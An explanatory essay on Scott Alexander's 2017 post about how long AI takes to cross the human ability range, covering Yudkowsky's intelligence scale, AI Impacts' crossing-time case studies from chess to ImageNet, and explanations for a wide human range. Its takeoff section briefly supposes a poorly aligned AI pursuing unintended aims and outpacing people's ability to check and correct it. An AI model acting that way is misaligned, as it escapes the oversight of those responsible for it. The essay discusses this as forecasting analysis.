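# Scott Alexander's "Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse": how long AI takes to cross the range of human ability

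## What did the post ask, and what was it arguing against?

Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* is an essay about how quickly artificial intelligence will move from ordinary human ability to the best human ability. Alexander, an American psychiatrist and essayist, published it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 2 August 2017. He was responding to the argument that people differ so little from one another, compared with the gulf between people and animals, that an AI able to match an average person should match a genius almost at once. Yet in the data he had seen, machines had usually needed decades to get from mediocre human performance to the best. Alexander found both the argument and the data convincing, and he tried to reconcile them.

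The argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer who founded the web forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The data come from Katja Grace, co-founder of the research project AI Impacts. According to the Future of Life Institute, the project's questions include how fast AI will develop and how much notice people can expect before disruptive change.

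The human range is the span of performance on a task from weak or beginning humans to the best human. The crossing time is the number of years between the first AI at the bottom of that range and the first above its top. Yudkowsky's argument suggests a very short crossing time, but Grace found that it was about forty years for chess.

### Yudkowsky's scales of intelligence

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky discussed two diagrams of intelligence that he used in lectures. The first shows the scale as it appears in everyday life, a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Those two seem like the limits of what a mind can be because people deal socially only with other people. The second diagram is a line with a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein near its left end, and it continues far to the right of them all.

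On the longer line, Einstein is very close to the village idiot. Yudkowsky argued that the distance between them is "tiny, in the space of brain designs", because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". By the same measure, the village idiot is very far from a chimpanzee. He added that a chimp could not tell which of the two humans was cleverer.

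Most of the essay concerns the empty stretch to the right of Einstein. Yudkowsky filled it with planet-sized computers from science fiction, and admitted that this was generalizing from fictional evidence. He also had a more sober reason for thinking there is plenty of room above Einstein. Human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, and they need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers, so they are unlikely to be near any limit. Yudkowsky did not predict in the essay when an AI would reach the village idiot's level, or how long it would then take to reach Einstein's. His stated purpose was to recommend a higher ideal than Einstein to people who want to think well.

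Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and told Yudkowsky that it looked wrong. He thought Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had come across the idea of a planet-sized brain at twelve. That gap explains why Hofstadter was surprised, but it hardly answers his objection to where the diagram placed Einstein.

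In the essay's comment thread, which opens with the question *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* (2008), Anna Salamon pointed out that Yudkowsky's line could measure either how much design work it takes to build a mind or how much that mind can accomplish. Chimps and humans are obviously much further apart than any two humans in design work, but she thought this was less obvious for accomplishment, especially for something like inventing technology. Yudkowsky replied "Fair point", though he doubted that the two graphs would differ as much as his readers supposed. He objected that anyone can make a scale of accomplishments as steep as they like, for instance by counting how often a mind has invented general relativity. Such a scale also measures luck. If one of two identical Einsteins were locked in an asylum, only the other would look like a genius. Yudkowsky wanted to plot whatever in the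 mind produces the accomplishments.

That is a reasonable thing to want, but it leaves the axis without a unit, and the list of brain parts doesn't provide one. Another reader in the thread noticed that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by that test the mouse belongs right beside Einstein. When LessWrong reran the essay, a reader in the discussion (*Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model*) thought the diagram greatly exaggerated the distance from humans to other primates relative to the distance between smart and dull humans. A more basic objection is that both of Yudkowsky's lines, and Hofstadter's correction, assume that minds fall into a single order from less to more intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) calls this assumption the linear model and argues against it.

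### Three claims that pass for one

Alexander applied this picture to AI timelines. He wrote that people naturally imagine AI might reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimp in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. But if the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the others, then for all anyone knows an AI could reach the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. He called this prospect disorienting and, "if the AI is poorly aligned", dangerous. A poorly aligned AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, and in this scenario they would have only a day to notice before it reached Einstein's level.

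To get from the anatomy of the brain to 2 January, one has to believe all of the following:

- Human brains closely resemble one another in design.
- Human performance therefore spans only a narrow band, compared with the distance below it.
- Developers will therefore need little time to take an AI across that band.

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that human brains are alike. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, which Alexander drew on, describes them as nearly identical compared with animal brains. But machines of the same design can perform very differently. The page gives the example of runners, whose bodies are also nearly identical, though the fastest cover a mile in about a quarter of the time a mediocre runner needs.

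A narrow band does not guarantee a short crossing time either. That time depends on the development effort, meaning the work needed to build a machine that reaches a given level, and on how fast people can do that work. A small improvement may take a great deal of work. AI Impacts therefore distinguishes performance from development effort, and remarks that arguments for a narrow human band "sometimes go further" and conclude that crossing it must take little effort too. If progress were fast enough, an AI could also cross a very wide range in a short time.

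Alexander's summary of Yudkowsky mixes claims about brain design with claims about performance. He wrote that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial in "any objective terms we choose", giving as examples the evolutionary work involved, the number of neurons, measurable differences in brain structure, and performance on various tasks. The first three are facts about design, but performance is what is in dispute, and AI Impacts thinks that on tasks people care about, the human range looks large relative to the space below it. The compressed version of the argument has lasted. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025), a LessWrong post, attributes to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom the idea that small differences in brain architecture imply an extremely quick step from subhuman to superhuman AI. Its author says the idea was pervasive at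 the time and calls it wrong.

### Takeoff, and the use of a slow crossing

Writers on AI call the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it a "takeoff". A fast or hard takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more, although some authors define the speeds by economic growth instead. AI crosses the human range at the beginning of this period. The crossing ends once an AI passes the best human, when the takeoff may still be far from finished.

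Yudkowsky did expect a fast takeoff, but the one-day crossing is Alexander's illustration and not Yudkowsky's estimate. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described an AI that begins to improve itself and does not level off, and wrote that the time from there to superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". His clock starts when the self-improvement does, which need not be when the AI matches a village idiot. His case for speed also rests mainly on the AI's ability to reinvest its gains in better algorithms and more hardware, so it could survive the discovery that the human range is wide. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Alexander himself later gave Yudkowsky's figure as anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point, but not decades. (Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated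 how long the crossing would take.)

The extreme version is called "foom". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) as a small team's system going from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. He is quite sympathetic to the scenario, but reports that the vast majority of his colleagues place it somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

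The crossing time matters because it is how long people would have to study, use and correct AI systems of roughly their own ability. An AI below the human range may be too weak to show the faults that will matter later, while one far above it may be too capable for anyone to check. Alexander had made this case in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), where he imagined fifty years between average-level and Einstein-level AI, enough to "work with them as equals, test and retest their programming", and build institutions for cooperation. If the crossing were very short, much of that work could not wait until the machines existed. Grace drew the same conclusion in episode 10 of the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that if a fast intelligence explosion is likely, people may have to prepare in advance for anything they want to happen after it.

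### Alexander's change of mind

The fifty-year scenario was not the one that Alexander believed in when he wrote the FAQ. He set it up in order to criticize it. Imagine, he wrote, an "IQ" scale that covers animals and machines as well as people, and suppose that computers gain two points on it every year. How long they spend in the human range then depends entirely on where the humans stand. He tried two placements, with these results:

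| Placement | Village idiot | Average human | Einstein | Idiot to Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans far apart | 60 points, in 2050 | 100 points, in 2070 | 200 points, in 2120 | 70 years |
| Humans close together | 90 points, in 2050 | 98 points, in 2054 | 100 points, in 2055 | 5 years |

The rate of progress is the same in both rows. Alexander preferred the second on evolutionary grounds. By his figures, evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps, and only about five million to get from chimps to humans. Getting from the average human to Einstein required no further evolution, since Einstein was a product of random variation in a structure that already existed. These figures add numbers to Yudkowsky's cosmic scale, but they measure how much evolution each stretch took. The FAQ doesn't discuss whether human engineers would find the same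 stretches easy.

Alexander's evidence from AI itself was the board game Go. In 1997 the best Go program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old with an eleven-stone handicap in the program's favor. As late as September 2015, he wrote, no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion, by four games to one. Alexander added fifty years to these dates to model what he called a "moderate" takeoff, in which AI is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far beyond Einstein in 2066. The example is weaker than it looked to him then, because the six months that impressed him cover only the last part of the human range, from professionals upward. Progress from Handtalk's win over the child to AlphaGo's win over Lee took nearly two decades.

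Contrary evidence was already available when Alexander posted the FAQ to LessWrong on 20 September 2016. Twenty months earlier, Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, had asked how long it takes to get from normal-human-level AI to Einstein-level AI. She looked at cases in which machines had already crossed most or all of the human range, and found gradual progress in both Go and chess. She inferred that general AI would also take some time to get from the level of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. If an AI's many separate skills each cross the human range slowly, and at different times, their combination is unlikely to cross it much faster.

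By August 2017 Alexander had read the AI Impacts material and found it "overall very convincing". He still thought AlphaGo was a big leap, but now saw it as the end of a long and fairly gradual climb. Yet he could not give up Yudkowsky's intuition that a mouse is immeasurably further from an average person than the average person is from Einstein. He wanted an explanation that would account for both this intuition and the decades of slow progress.

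Alexander spends the rest of the post considering possible explanations. He begins with an idea from the AI Impacts page, that harmful mutations leave people with widely varying abilities despite their common design. He then considers whether brains built for other purposes play chess only by a clumsy kind of emulation, and whether AIs fall in the human range by averaging superhuman skills with subhuman ones. He finds that each idea leaves something unexplained. Finally, under the heading "Theory 1.1", he returns to the mutations and adds that humans may be so far above every other animal that even the variation among them is enormous. In that case the naive scale would be right after all, and Einstein would belong about where Hofstadter wanted to put him. Alexander thinks this fits the data very well and finds it shocking. He ends by saying that the theory might be "totally on the wrong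 track", but that he is having trouble thinking of any other reason why the human range could be so big.

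## How long did AI take to cross the human range in each domain?

To measure a crossing time, we need a beginner's level, the best human's level, and the years in which machines first passed each. We don't need a unit of intelligence, because stretching or squeezing the scale between the two levels doesn't change those years. Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could therefore disagree about where Einstein belongs on a line and still agree about the dates. They would have to agree on the two levels, though, and most of the problems with the data begin with choosing them.

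AI Impacts has twice estimated how long AI took to cross the human range. Alexander used the 2015 estimates, which cover five domains. The later case studies are more careful, and most came out in October 2020, three years after his post.

### The five cases Alexander had seen

The 2015 evidence from AI Impacts is thinner than Alexander's claim in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that the slow crossings had occurred "in field after field". Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from a mediocre rating to a world champion's, which Alexander rounded up to "fifty years or so". Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range, and had not yet reached the top. In checkers, a 1952 program could challenge a respectable amateur, and about forty years later, in 1994, Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player ever. AI Impacts knew nothing about the progress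 in between.

The remaining two cases are not complete crossings. Robots that handle objects were still clumsy and slow, and the roboticist Aaron Dollar estimated that in twenty years they had covered less than one percent of the distance to human level. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI took two or three years to get from the level of the lesser champions to that of IBM's Watson, which beat Ken Jennings in 2011. AI Impacts guessed that the distance from beginner to champion is at least four times as large, and so estimated that crossing the whole range would take at least a decade.

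Even the chess graph was partly a forecast, because the top of it was extrapolated. L. Stephen Coles drew it for *Computer Chess*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, when IBM's Deep Blue was still a plan. He fitted one line to the machines, which were gaining 40 rating points a year, and another to the best humans, who were gaining two, and extended both until they met in 1997 at about 2,820 points. Deep Blue did beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, that year.

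### Chess, from 800 to 2902

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) replaces the graph with two dated machines, compared by Elo rating. The Elo system predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. If one player leads by D points, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91, or odds of ten to one. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the odds between a beginner at 800 and Kasparov at his peak of 2851 are about 134,000 to one. No match could test that directly. The estimate comes from chains of players who are each close enough to the next to win sometimes.

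The lower mark is the rating of about 800 that a program by Alex Bernstein and his colleagues had in 1957. The upper mark is the 2902 that Rybka 1.2 reached in 2006 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, passing Kasparov's 2851. Ratings therefore rose 2,102 points in 49 years, or about 43 points a year. At this pace, each year's best program would be expected to score only 56% against the previous year's.

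AI Impacts did not count Deep Blue's victory in 1997 as the end of the crossing, because winning a match does not prove that the winner has the higher rating. Counting it would shorten the crossing to forty years.

The start date is less certain. The 800 figure comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose source AI Impacts could not find. The caption in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) puts the program at "infant" level in 1956, a year earlier than AI Impacts reads the chart. Coles's graph shows a machine above 1000 in around 1950, several years before Bernstein's program, which may have been the first to play complete chess. AI Impacts considered none of these early sources very reliable. It preferred Moravec's date partly because a later start shortens the crossing, so an error would favor the view that the human range is narrow.

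In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, checked the later ratings by a method that does not depend on who won. He used a strong chess engine to evaluate the moves that machines played in major events from 1978 to 2015, and converted the accuracy of those moves into ratings. He found steady progress and concluded that the early estimates were "basically right". But his error bars are wide, with Chess 4.7, a program from 1978, rated at 2120, give or take 490.

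Regan also warns that games between computers do not connect to the human rating system. Rybka's lead over Kasparov was only 51 points, which implies an expected score of 57%, so a modest rating error could erase it. The Swedish testers had calibrated their list against human players, though in 2000. But computers were gaining 43 points a year, so even a 100-point error would change the date they finished crossing the human range by only two or three years.

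The crossing is still long without the doubtful rating from 1957. Mac Hack VI, a program by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, played in human tournaments and had a rating of 1529 at the end of 1968, close to the average for rated American players. Rybka passed Kasparov 38 years later.

Chess programs kept improving at about their usual pace after they passed the best human. By July 2020 the top program was rated 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts AI's expected win rate against the strongest human player of all time at 98.8%.

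### The other case studies

AI Impacts (2020) published four more studies in the same month, on Go, English draughts (checkers), the video game StarCraft, and classifying photographs. An earlier study, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018), covers the diagnosis of a diabetic eye disease from images of the back of the eye. The table also shows how many years machines spent below the lower mark, counted from the first known attempt.

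| Domain | Lower mark | Upper mark | Years below the lower mark | Crossing time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 0 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the top-ranked player, 2017 | Under 19 | Over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the champion, 1994 | About 4 | About 38, and at least 33 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 0 | About 20 |
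| ImageNet photographs | Untrained human, 2012 | Trained human, 2015 | Over 14 | 3 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | Not applicable | "Around ten", though the dates are 20 years apart |

The date when AI finished crossing the human range in Go is inferred from win rates. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017, and by October a new version was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, argues that if the May version could win even slightly more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half. The date when AI entered the human range is less certain because early Go programs did not usually enter tournaments, so estimates of their strength in the 1980s are informed guesses, some of them by the programmer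 David Fotland.

In *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), AI Impacts infers that Arthur Samuel's draughts program had reached beginner level by about 1956, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points when shareholders saw a demonstration. At the top of the human range, Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, but drew six games with him and took the title when he withdrew because of cancer. AI Impacts calls its data somewhat unreliable because it found discrepancies in the accounts it used. Still, the dates would have to be wrong by decades for the crossing to have been short.

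Of the games, StarCraft has the least complete crossing of the human range. The start date in Korzekwa (2020) is an impression from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who thought a program could have beaten a new player ever since the *Brood War* edition of 1998. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional who seems to have placed thirteenth in that season's championship circuit, at the sequel, *StarCraft II*. Korzekwa's table calls this level "superhuman", but his text supports only a high professional level. AlphaStar later placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, or about the top 135, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agreed with critics who said AlphaStar won because it controlled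 the game faster and more accurately than any person can. The twenty years between the two dates is therefore too short for a crossing all the way to the best human.

### Why photographs took three years

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. In the test that AI Impacts used, a person or program makes five guesses about what a photograph shows, and scores if any of them is right. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people took the test for as long as they were willing, and their median accuracy was 81%, which is an error rate of 19%. The neural network AlexNet beat that in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%. The top of the human range is the 5.1% error rate of one annotator who had practiced on a few hundred images. A deeper network beat that three years later, in 2015, with an error rate of 4.5%.

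The three years for ImageNet probably cover only part of the human range, because the upper mark is one annotator who had practiced for a while, far from a Kasparov. Hardly anyone classifies ImageNet photographs competitively, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of training. The lower mark is also high, because an "untrained" adult has spent a lifetime recognizing objects. Machines took more than fourteen years to reach it, counting from LeNet, an image-recognition network of 1998. In chess, by contrast, programs reached beginner level almost immediately and then took half a century to reach the top of the human range. Of all the cases, ImageNet comes closest to Yudkowsky's picture of a long road to the village idiot and a short step to Einstein, though only if a single annotator can stand in for Einstein.

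The short crossing may reflect fast progress rather than a narrow range. During these years researchers learned to train deep neural networks on graphics chips, and the best ImageNet error rate had already fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to AlexNet's 15.3%.

Diabetic retinopathy suggests that AI does not always cross the human range quickly in perception tasks. Johnson compares programs with the average of fourteen ophthalmologists, who caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. The first program, in 1996, caught more cases (88.4%) but correctly cleared fewer healthy patients (83.5%). Google's 2016 system reached 97.5% and 93.4% at one setting, roughly level with the specialists. The comparison has no beginner benchmark, so it covers only a small part of the human range, near the top. Even that part took twenty years to cross by the dates given, and products in general use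 may not have fully crossed it. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans, in which most did no better than human graders.

### Moving the marks

For Go, the answer varies about sixtyfold depending on where the range starts. AI took six months to get from professional level to Lee Sedol's level, and about nineteen years to get there from Handtalk's win over a child. Getting from beginner level to Ke Jie's level took more than thirty years. The longest figure is the right one for the whole human range, but the six months is more relevant to how much warning professionals will get.

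The upper mark can also be set differently. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up a question from AI Impacts, treats the same 5.1% ImageNet error rate as average human performance. It sets the beginner level at about double that rate and the superhuman threshold at half of it, which gives a crossing from 2013 to 2017. Those four years are close to the other study's three, but the 5.1% represents different people in the two studies.

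The project also adds a case that AI Impacts left out, the fixed-bet version of Texas hold 'em poker. Eighteen years passed between Loki, a better-than-average program in 1997, and Cepheus, which was effectively unbeatable in 2015. Poker has hidden cards and bluffing, so slow crossings are not limited to games in which both players see everything. However, poker programmers tested their programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, which makes the lower part of the range hard to date. This also makes progress look sudden, because few people keep records while a program is still losing to amateurs.

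### Tasks that never get a graph

Most of the domains where AI took a long time to cross the human range are games. AI Impacts acknowledged in 2015 that slow progress might be less common elsewhere, and that it had not looked into arithmetic. That year Grace noted that chess, Go, poker and backgammon programs use different algorithms, but that the games are similar enough that they could all be exceptions. She also listed arithmetic, narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games as cases where machines seemed to have taken years rather than decades. Alexander left out these qualifications when he wrote "field after field".

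Readers raised the problem again in the comments on *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Kaj Sotala pointed out that "computer" was once a job title. Machines passed the people who did arithmetic for a living so quickly that the profession vanished, and nobody graphs machines slowly catching up with the best human at arithmetic. A commenter called alexsloat added that nobody holds contests between people and computers in compiling spreadsheets or in political glad-handing, because one side would have no chance.

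Another reader, Eponymous, replied that this answers a different question. It explains why people and machines are so often near the same level on the tasks where we compare them, but Alexander wanted to know why machines take so long to get from the bottom of the human range to the top on those tasks. The existence of tasks like arithmetic doesn't explain why this took so long in chess. alexsloat agreed.

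Then a commenter called Luminous Pretense pointed out that part of the objection still holds. At any given moment, machines are more likely to be inside the human range on a task where that range is wide. Suppose that machines take one year to cross the range on each of nine tasks and forty years on a tenth, with the starting dates scattered evenly. Someone who picks a task on which machines are currently inside the range will pick the slow one about four times in five, although it is only one task in ten.

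The reply and the counter-reply are both right. Chess, Go and draughts are enough to refute the claim that AI must always cross the human range quickly, regardless of any selection effect, but they can't establish that crossing it typically takes decades. That would require a representative sample of tasks, and Sotala doubted that anyone could draw one, since nobody has a good theory of what counts as a single task.

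## Why might the human range be so wide?

Human brains are so alike that it is odd machines needed decades to cross the human range in chess and Go, even if those games are unusual. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* considers four explanations. Alexander took the first from Grace, who had worked it out two years earlier in reply to Yudkowsky's argument.

### Damaged copies of one design

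Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that the most intelligent humans may simply be better copies of a design that everyone shares, so the similarity of human brains does not mean that a highly intelligent machine would be easy to build once a less intelligent one exists.

Grace's analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that all look the same, though some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. Their owner is also building a vehicle, which is not quite as fast as the slowest car. Since the cars are so similar, the owner expects the new vehicle to be very fast soon after it reaches two miles per hour. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which someone could repair in an afternoon because the car already contains nearly all the design work that a fast one needs. The homemade vehicle contains none of that work, and Grace puts it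 two centuries away from the same speed.

In people, harmful mutations correspond to the broken fuel tank, and the ones a person carries are called their mutational load. Each generation adds new mutations, and natural selection removes some of the old ones. Suppose every generation adds one harmful mutation to the average person, while selection removes one percent of the existing ones. The average load will settle at about a hundred, where gains and losses balance. By chance, some people will have more than a hundred and others fewer, so their abilities will differ. As AI Impacts explains, this balance depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm that an average mutation does. It does not depend on how hard it would be for an engineer to improve the brain.

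Grace's argument implies that we can't infer a small development effort from the similarity of human brains. A developer whose machine matches the village idiot may still have a great deal of work left before it matches Einstein. But we can't infer a large effort from the wide spread of human ability either. Grace allows that the spread would be some evidence about development effort if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

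Grace's most extreme example is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, but that didn't suggest it was about to pass living humans. A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which matters most. Grace agreed, and said her point was that a similar structure is not enough. The commenter also asked whether AIs might improve quickly by becoming better copies of their own design. Grace doubted it, because the best AI is by definition the best anyone has designed, and it would be strange for developers to have a good design but only broken copies of it.

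Alexander is "usually a fan" of explanations from mutational load, but he thought this one left too much unexplained because it didn't address the far larger gap between people and mice. His complaint is fair if mutations are supposed to explain why the human range is wide compared with everything below it. It doesn't affect Grace's conclusion about development effort, which would hold even if the range were narrow.

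### Chess on a brain built for other things

Alexander next suggested that people may just be terrible at chess. Some seem unable to look even one move ahead, so the worst human play may be close to the worst possible play. The brain has plenty of power for other tasks, such as solving complicated equations in milliseconds to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads.

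Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game. It performs only a couple of operations per second, however fast the computer is. A brain that evolved for swinging through trees might have to play chess in a similarly roundabout way, using a workaround that mice would lack. Weak players would then be using a small fraction of their brain's power, while chess masters, some of whom describe just "seeing" patterns on the board, would be using much more of it.

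Alexander objected to this explanation using the example of self-driving cars. Driving means recognizing objects and moving around them, which is about as close as a modern task gets to what brains evolved to do. If clumsy emulation caused wide human ranges, the range for driving should be narrow. But his impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best. This was only an impression, and people do need lessons before they can drive. Still, it is a reason to doubt that emulation explains every wide range, though it may explain much of the range in chess.

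A commenter called cnq7 thought the explanation lay instead in how the chess programs searched. The early ones examined every possible sequence of moves to some fixed depth. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one turn further multiplies the work by about 35. Search depth therefore grows only at a steady rate even when computer speed grows exponentially. Human experts discard most lines without examining them, because they have learned which patterns matter.

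Alexander replied that this made things more mysterious, because it was unclear why checking millions of moves and having good heuristics should so often work about equally well. Another reader, Kurt Dietrich, answered that they didn't in the early days, when programs built on heuristics lost badly to programs that used brute force. But Dietrich was comparing two kinds of program, which doesn't explain why brute-force programs spent so long within the range of human ability.

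### Very good at some things, very bad at others

A machine whose average performance is in the human range might be superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others. Self-driving cars have split-second reflexes and don't get lost, but Alexander thought they were much worse than people at coping with ice or with an animal running into the street. Long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people could still exploit chess programs' weaknesses with "anti-computer" strategies, and a person and a computer together could beat either alone. Dietrich mentioned endgame positions that people could solve but the best programs of 2017 could not.

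This could make a crossing long even if people differed little on each part. Suppose driving consists of ten skills, and machines take one year to cross the human range on each but start on a new skill only every two years. Crossing all ten ranges would take nineteen years, and for seventeen of those years machines would be better than any human at some skills and worse than any human at others.

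Alexander had no doubt that this happens, but he was surprised that the average would fall within human variation so often. If the human range were narrow, an average of very high and very low scores would usually fall outside it. So the explanation works best if the range is already wide, which is what he was trying to explain.

### A scale for mice and Einstein

In "Theory 1.1" Alexander keeps the mutation explanation but drops Yudkowsky's diagram. If an undamaged human mind is far above every other animal's, mutations can greatly reduce a person's ability and still leave it well above a chimp's. He illustrates this with an imaginary "Zoological IQ", on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200.

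Suppose that an AI project starts at zero and gains four points a year. It reaches the chimp after five years and needs another 45 to reach Einstein. The human range takes up 37.5 of those years. But the project might instead double its score at regular intervals, in which case the ratios between scores matter and the differences don't. For a climb from score a to score b, the two rules are

steady gain: years = (b − a) / points gained per year

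steady doubling: years = log₂(b / a) × years per doubling

A doubling time of 2.5 years makes the two rules agree on the stretch from mouse to chimp. Above the chimp they diverge:

| Stretch | Points | Years at 4 points a year | Doublings | Years at 2.5 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimp | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Chimp to village idiot | 30 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Village idiot to average person | 50 | 12.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
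| Average person to Einstein | 100 | 25 | 1 | 2.5 |

With steady doubling, the AI crosses the human range in five years instead of 37.5, although nobody has moved on the scale.

Changing the scale has the same effect as changing the growth curve. If we replace each score with its base-2 logarithm, the mouse gets 3.3, the chimp 4.3, the village idiot 5.6, the average person 6.6 and Einstein 7.6. The order stays the same, but doubling every 2.5 years becomes a gain of one point every 2.5 years. The example gives no basis for deciding which scale is right. Ordinary IQ doesn't either, because testers set its points by comparing people with one another, so a score of 200 does not mean twice the ability of 100.

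Chess has the same ambiguity. Ratings rose by a fairly steady number of points a year while computer speed grew exponentially, so a graph of progress is roughly a straight line if it plots ratings and a steep curve if it plots computer speed. Theory 1.1 fits the slow crossings, as Alexander says, but he was free to choose the scores used to measure them.

Alexander defends the idea with an analogy to whales. He writes that two subspecies of blue whale differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do, and that humans might be to brainpower what whales are to size. The size claim is true of the difference in tonnes, but not of the ratio. An elephant weighs more than a billion billion times as much as a bacterium, while one blue whale is at most a few times as heavy as another.

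### What brain size can tell us

Alexander looked for real measurements to replace his invented scores, and began with the encephalization quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. According to the encyclopedia article *Cognition and Intelligence*, a quotient of 1.0 means the brain is exactly the expected size. Alexander's figures are 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mouse and chimp is bigger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the gap between chimp and human is bigger as a difference (five units against two). Alexander noticed this and didn't know which comparison to use.

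Even if read correctly, the quotient wouldn't help much with the human range, because it gives one number for a whole species and doesn't measure how far apart two people are. It is also only a rough guide to intelligence across species. The encyclopedia article gives dolphins a quotient of up to 4.5, well above the 1.5 to 3.0 of monkeys and apes.

In a sample of 46 European-American men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters, a gap of 450. Chimps have between 275 and 500. Alexander wrote that the gap between the largest and smallest human brains is "about the same" as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimp's. That is generous, since the second gap is 550 with the largest chimp brain and 775 with the smallest, which makes the human gap 58% to 82% of it. He would also adjust somewhat in chimps' favor because they weigh a bit less than people. His comparison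 is weaker in ratios, because the largest human brain is 1.4 times the smallest, while the smallest is 2.1 to 3.8 times the size of a chimp's.

The man with the smallest brain is unlikely to be the village idiot, since Grace puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence at roughly one third. By her very rough calculation, doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points at chess. Going from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters is about half a doubling, so by her figure it would add about 150 of the roughly 2,000 points that separate a beginner from a world champion.

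Brain volume therefore explains very little of the human range in chess. Alexander expected something like this, because most mutations that harm the brain should make it less efficient without making it smaller. He concluded that brain size probably understates how much people vary, but he couldn't measure by how much, so the proxies do little to support or weaken Theory 1.1.

### Training and the other human abilities

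Some of those 2,000 points have nothing to do with differences between brains. A commenter on Grace's post about the slow crossings pointed out that chess champions are both intelligent and highly trained, and that most of their lead over a beginner could come from the training. The commenter compared people to language models, which developers first train on general text and then "fine-tune" by training them further on a particular task. Fine-tuning a model on British history makes it much better at answering questions about British history, and the gap between the model before and after fine-tuning might once have taken twenty years of AI progress to close. Those twenty years would be a poor measure of the range of general ability. To measure that range, the commenter would keep the specialized training constant, preferably at zero, and vary only the general training.

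The objection is a good one, because every grandmaster was once a beginner, so training can take a single person across most of the range. But training can't explain the whole range, since plenty of people study chess for years without getting near the top. AI Impacts had partly anticipated the objection, and wrote that general intelligence might behave differently from board games because training matters less to it. Chess programs still took about half a century to get from beginner to champion, but that doesn't show that untrained people differ that much in ability.

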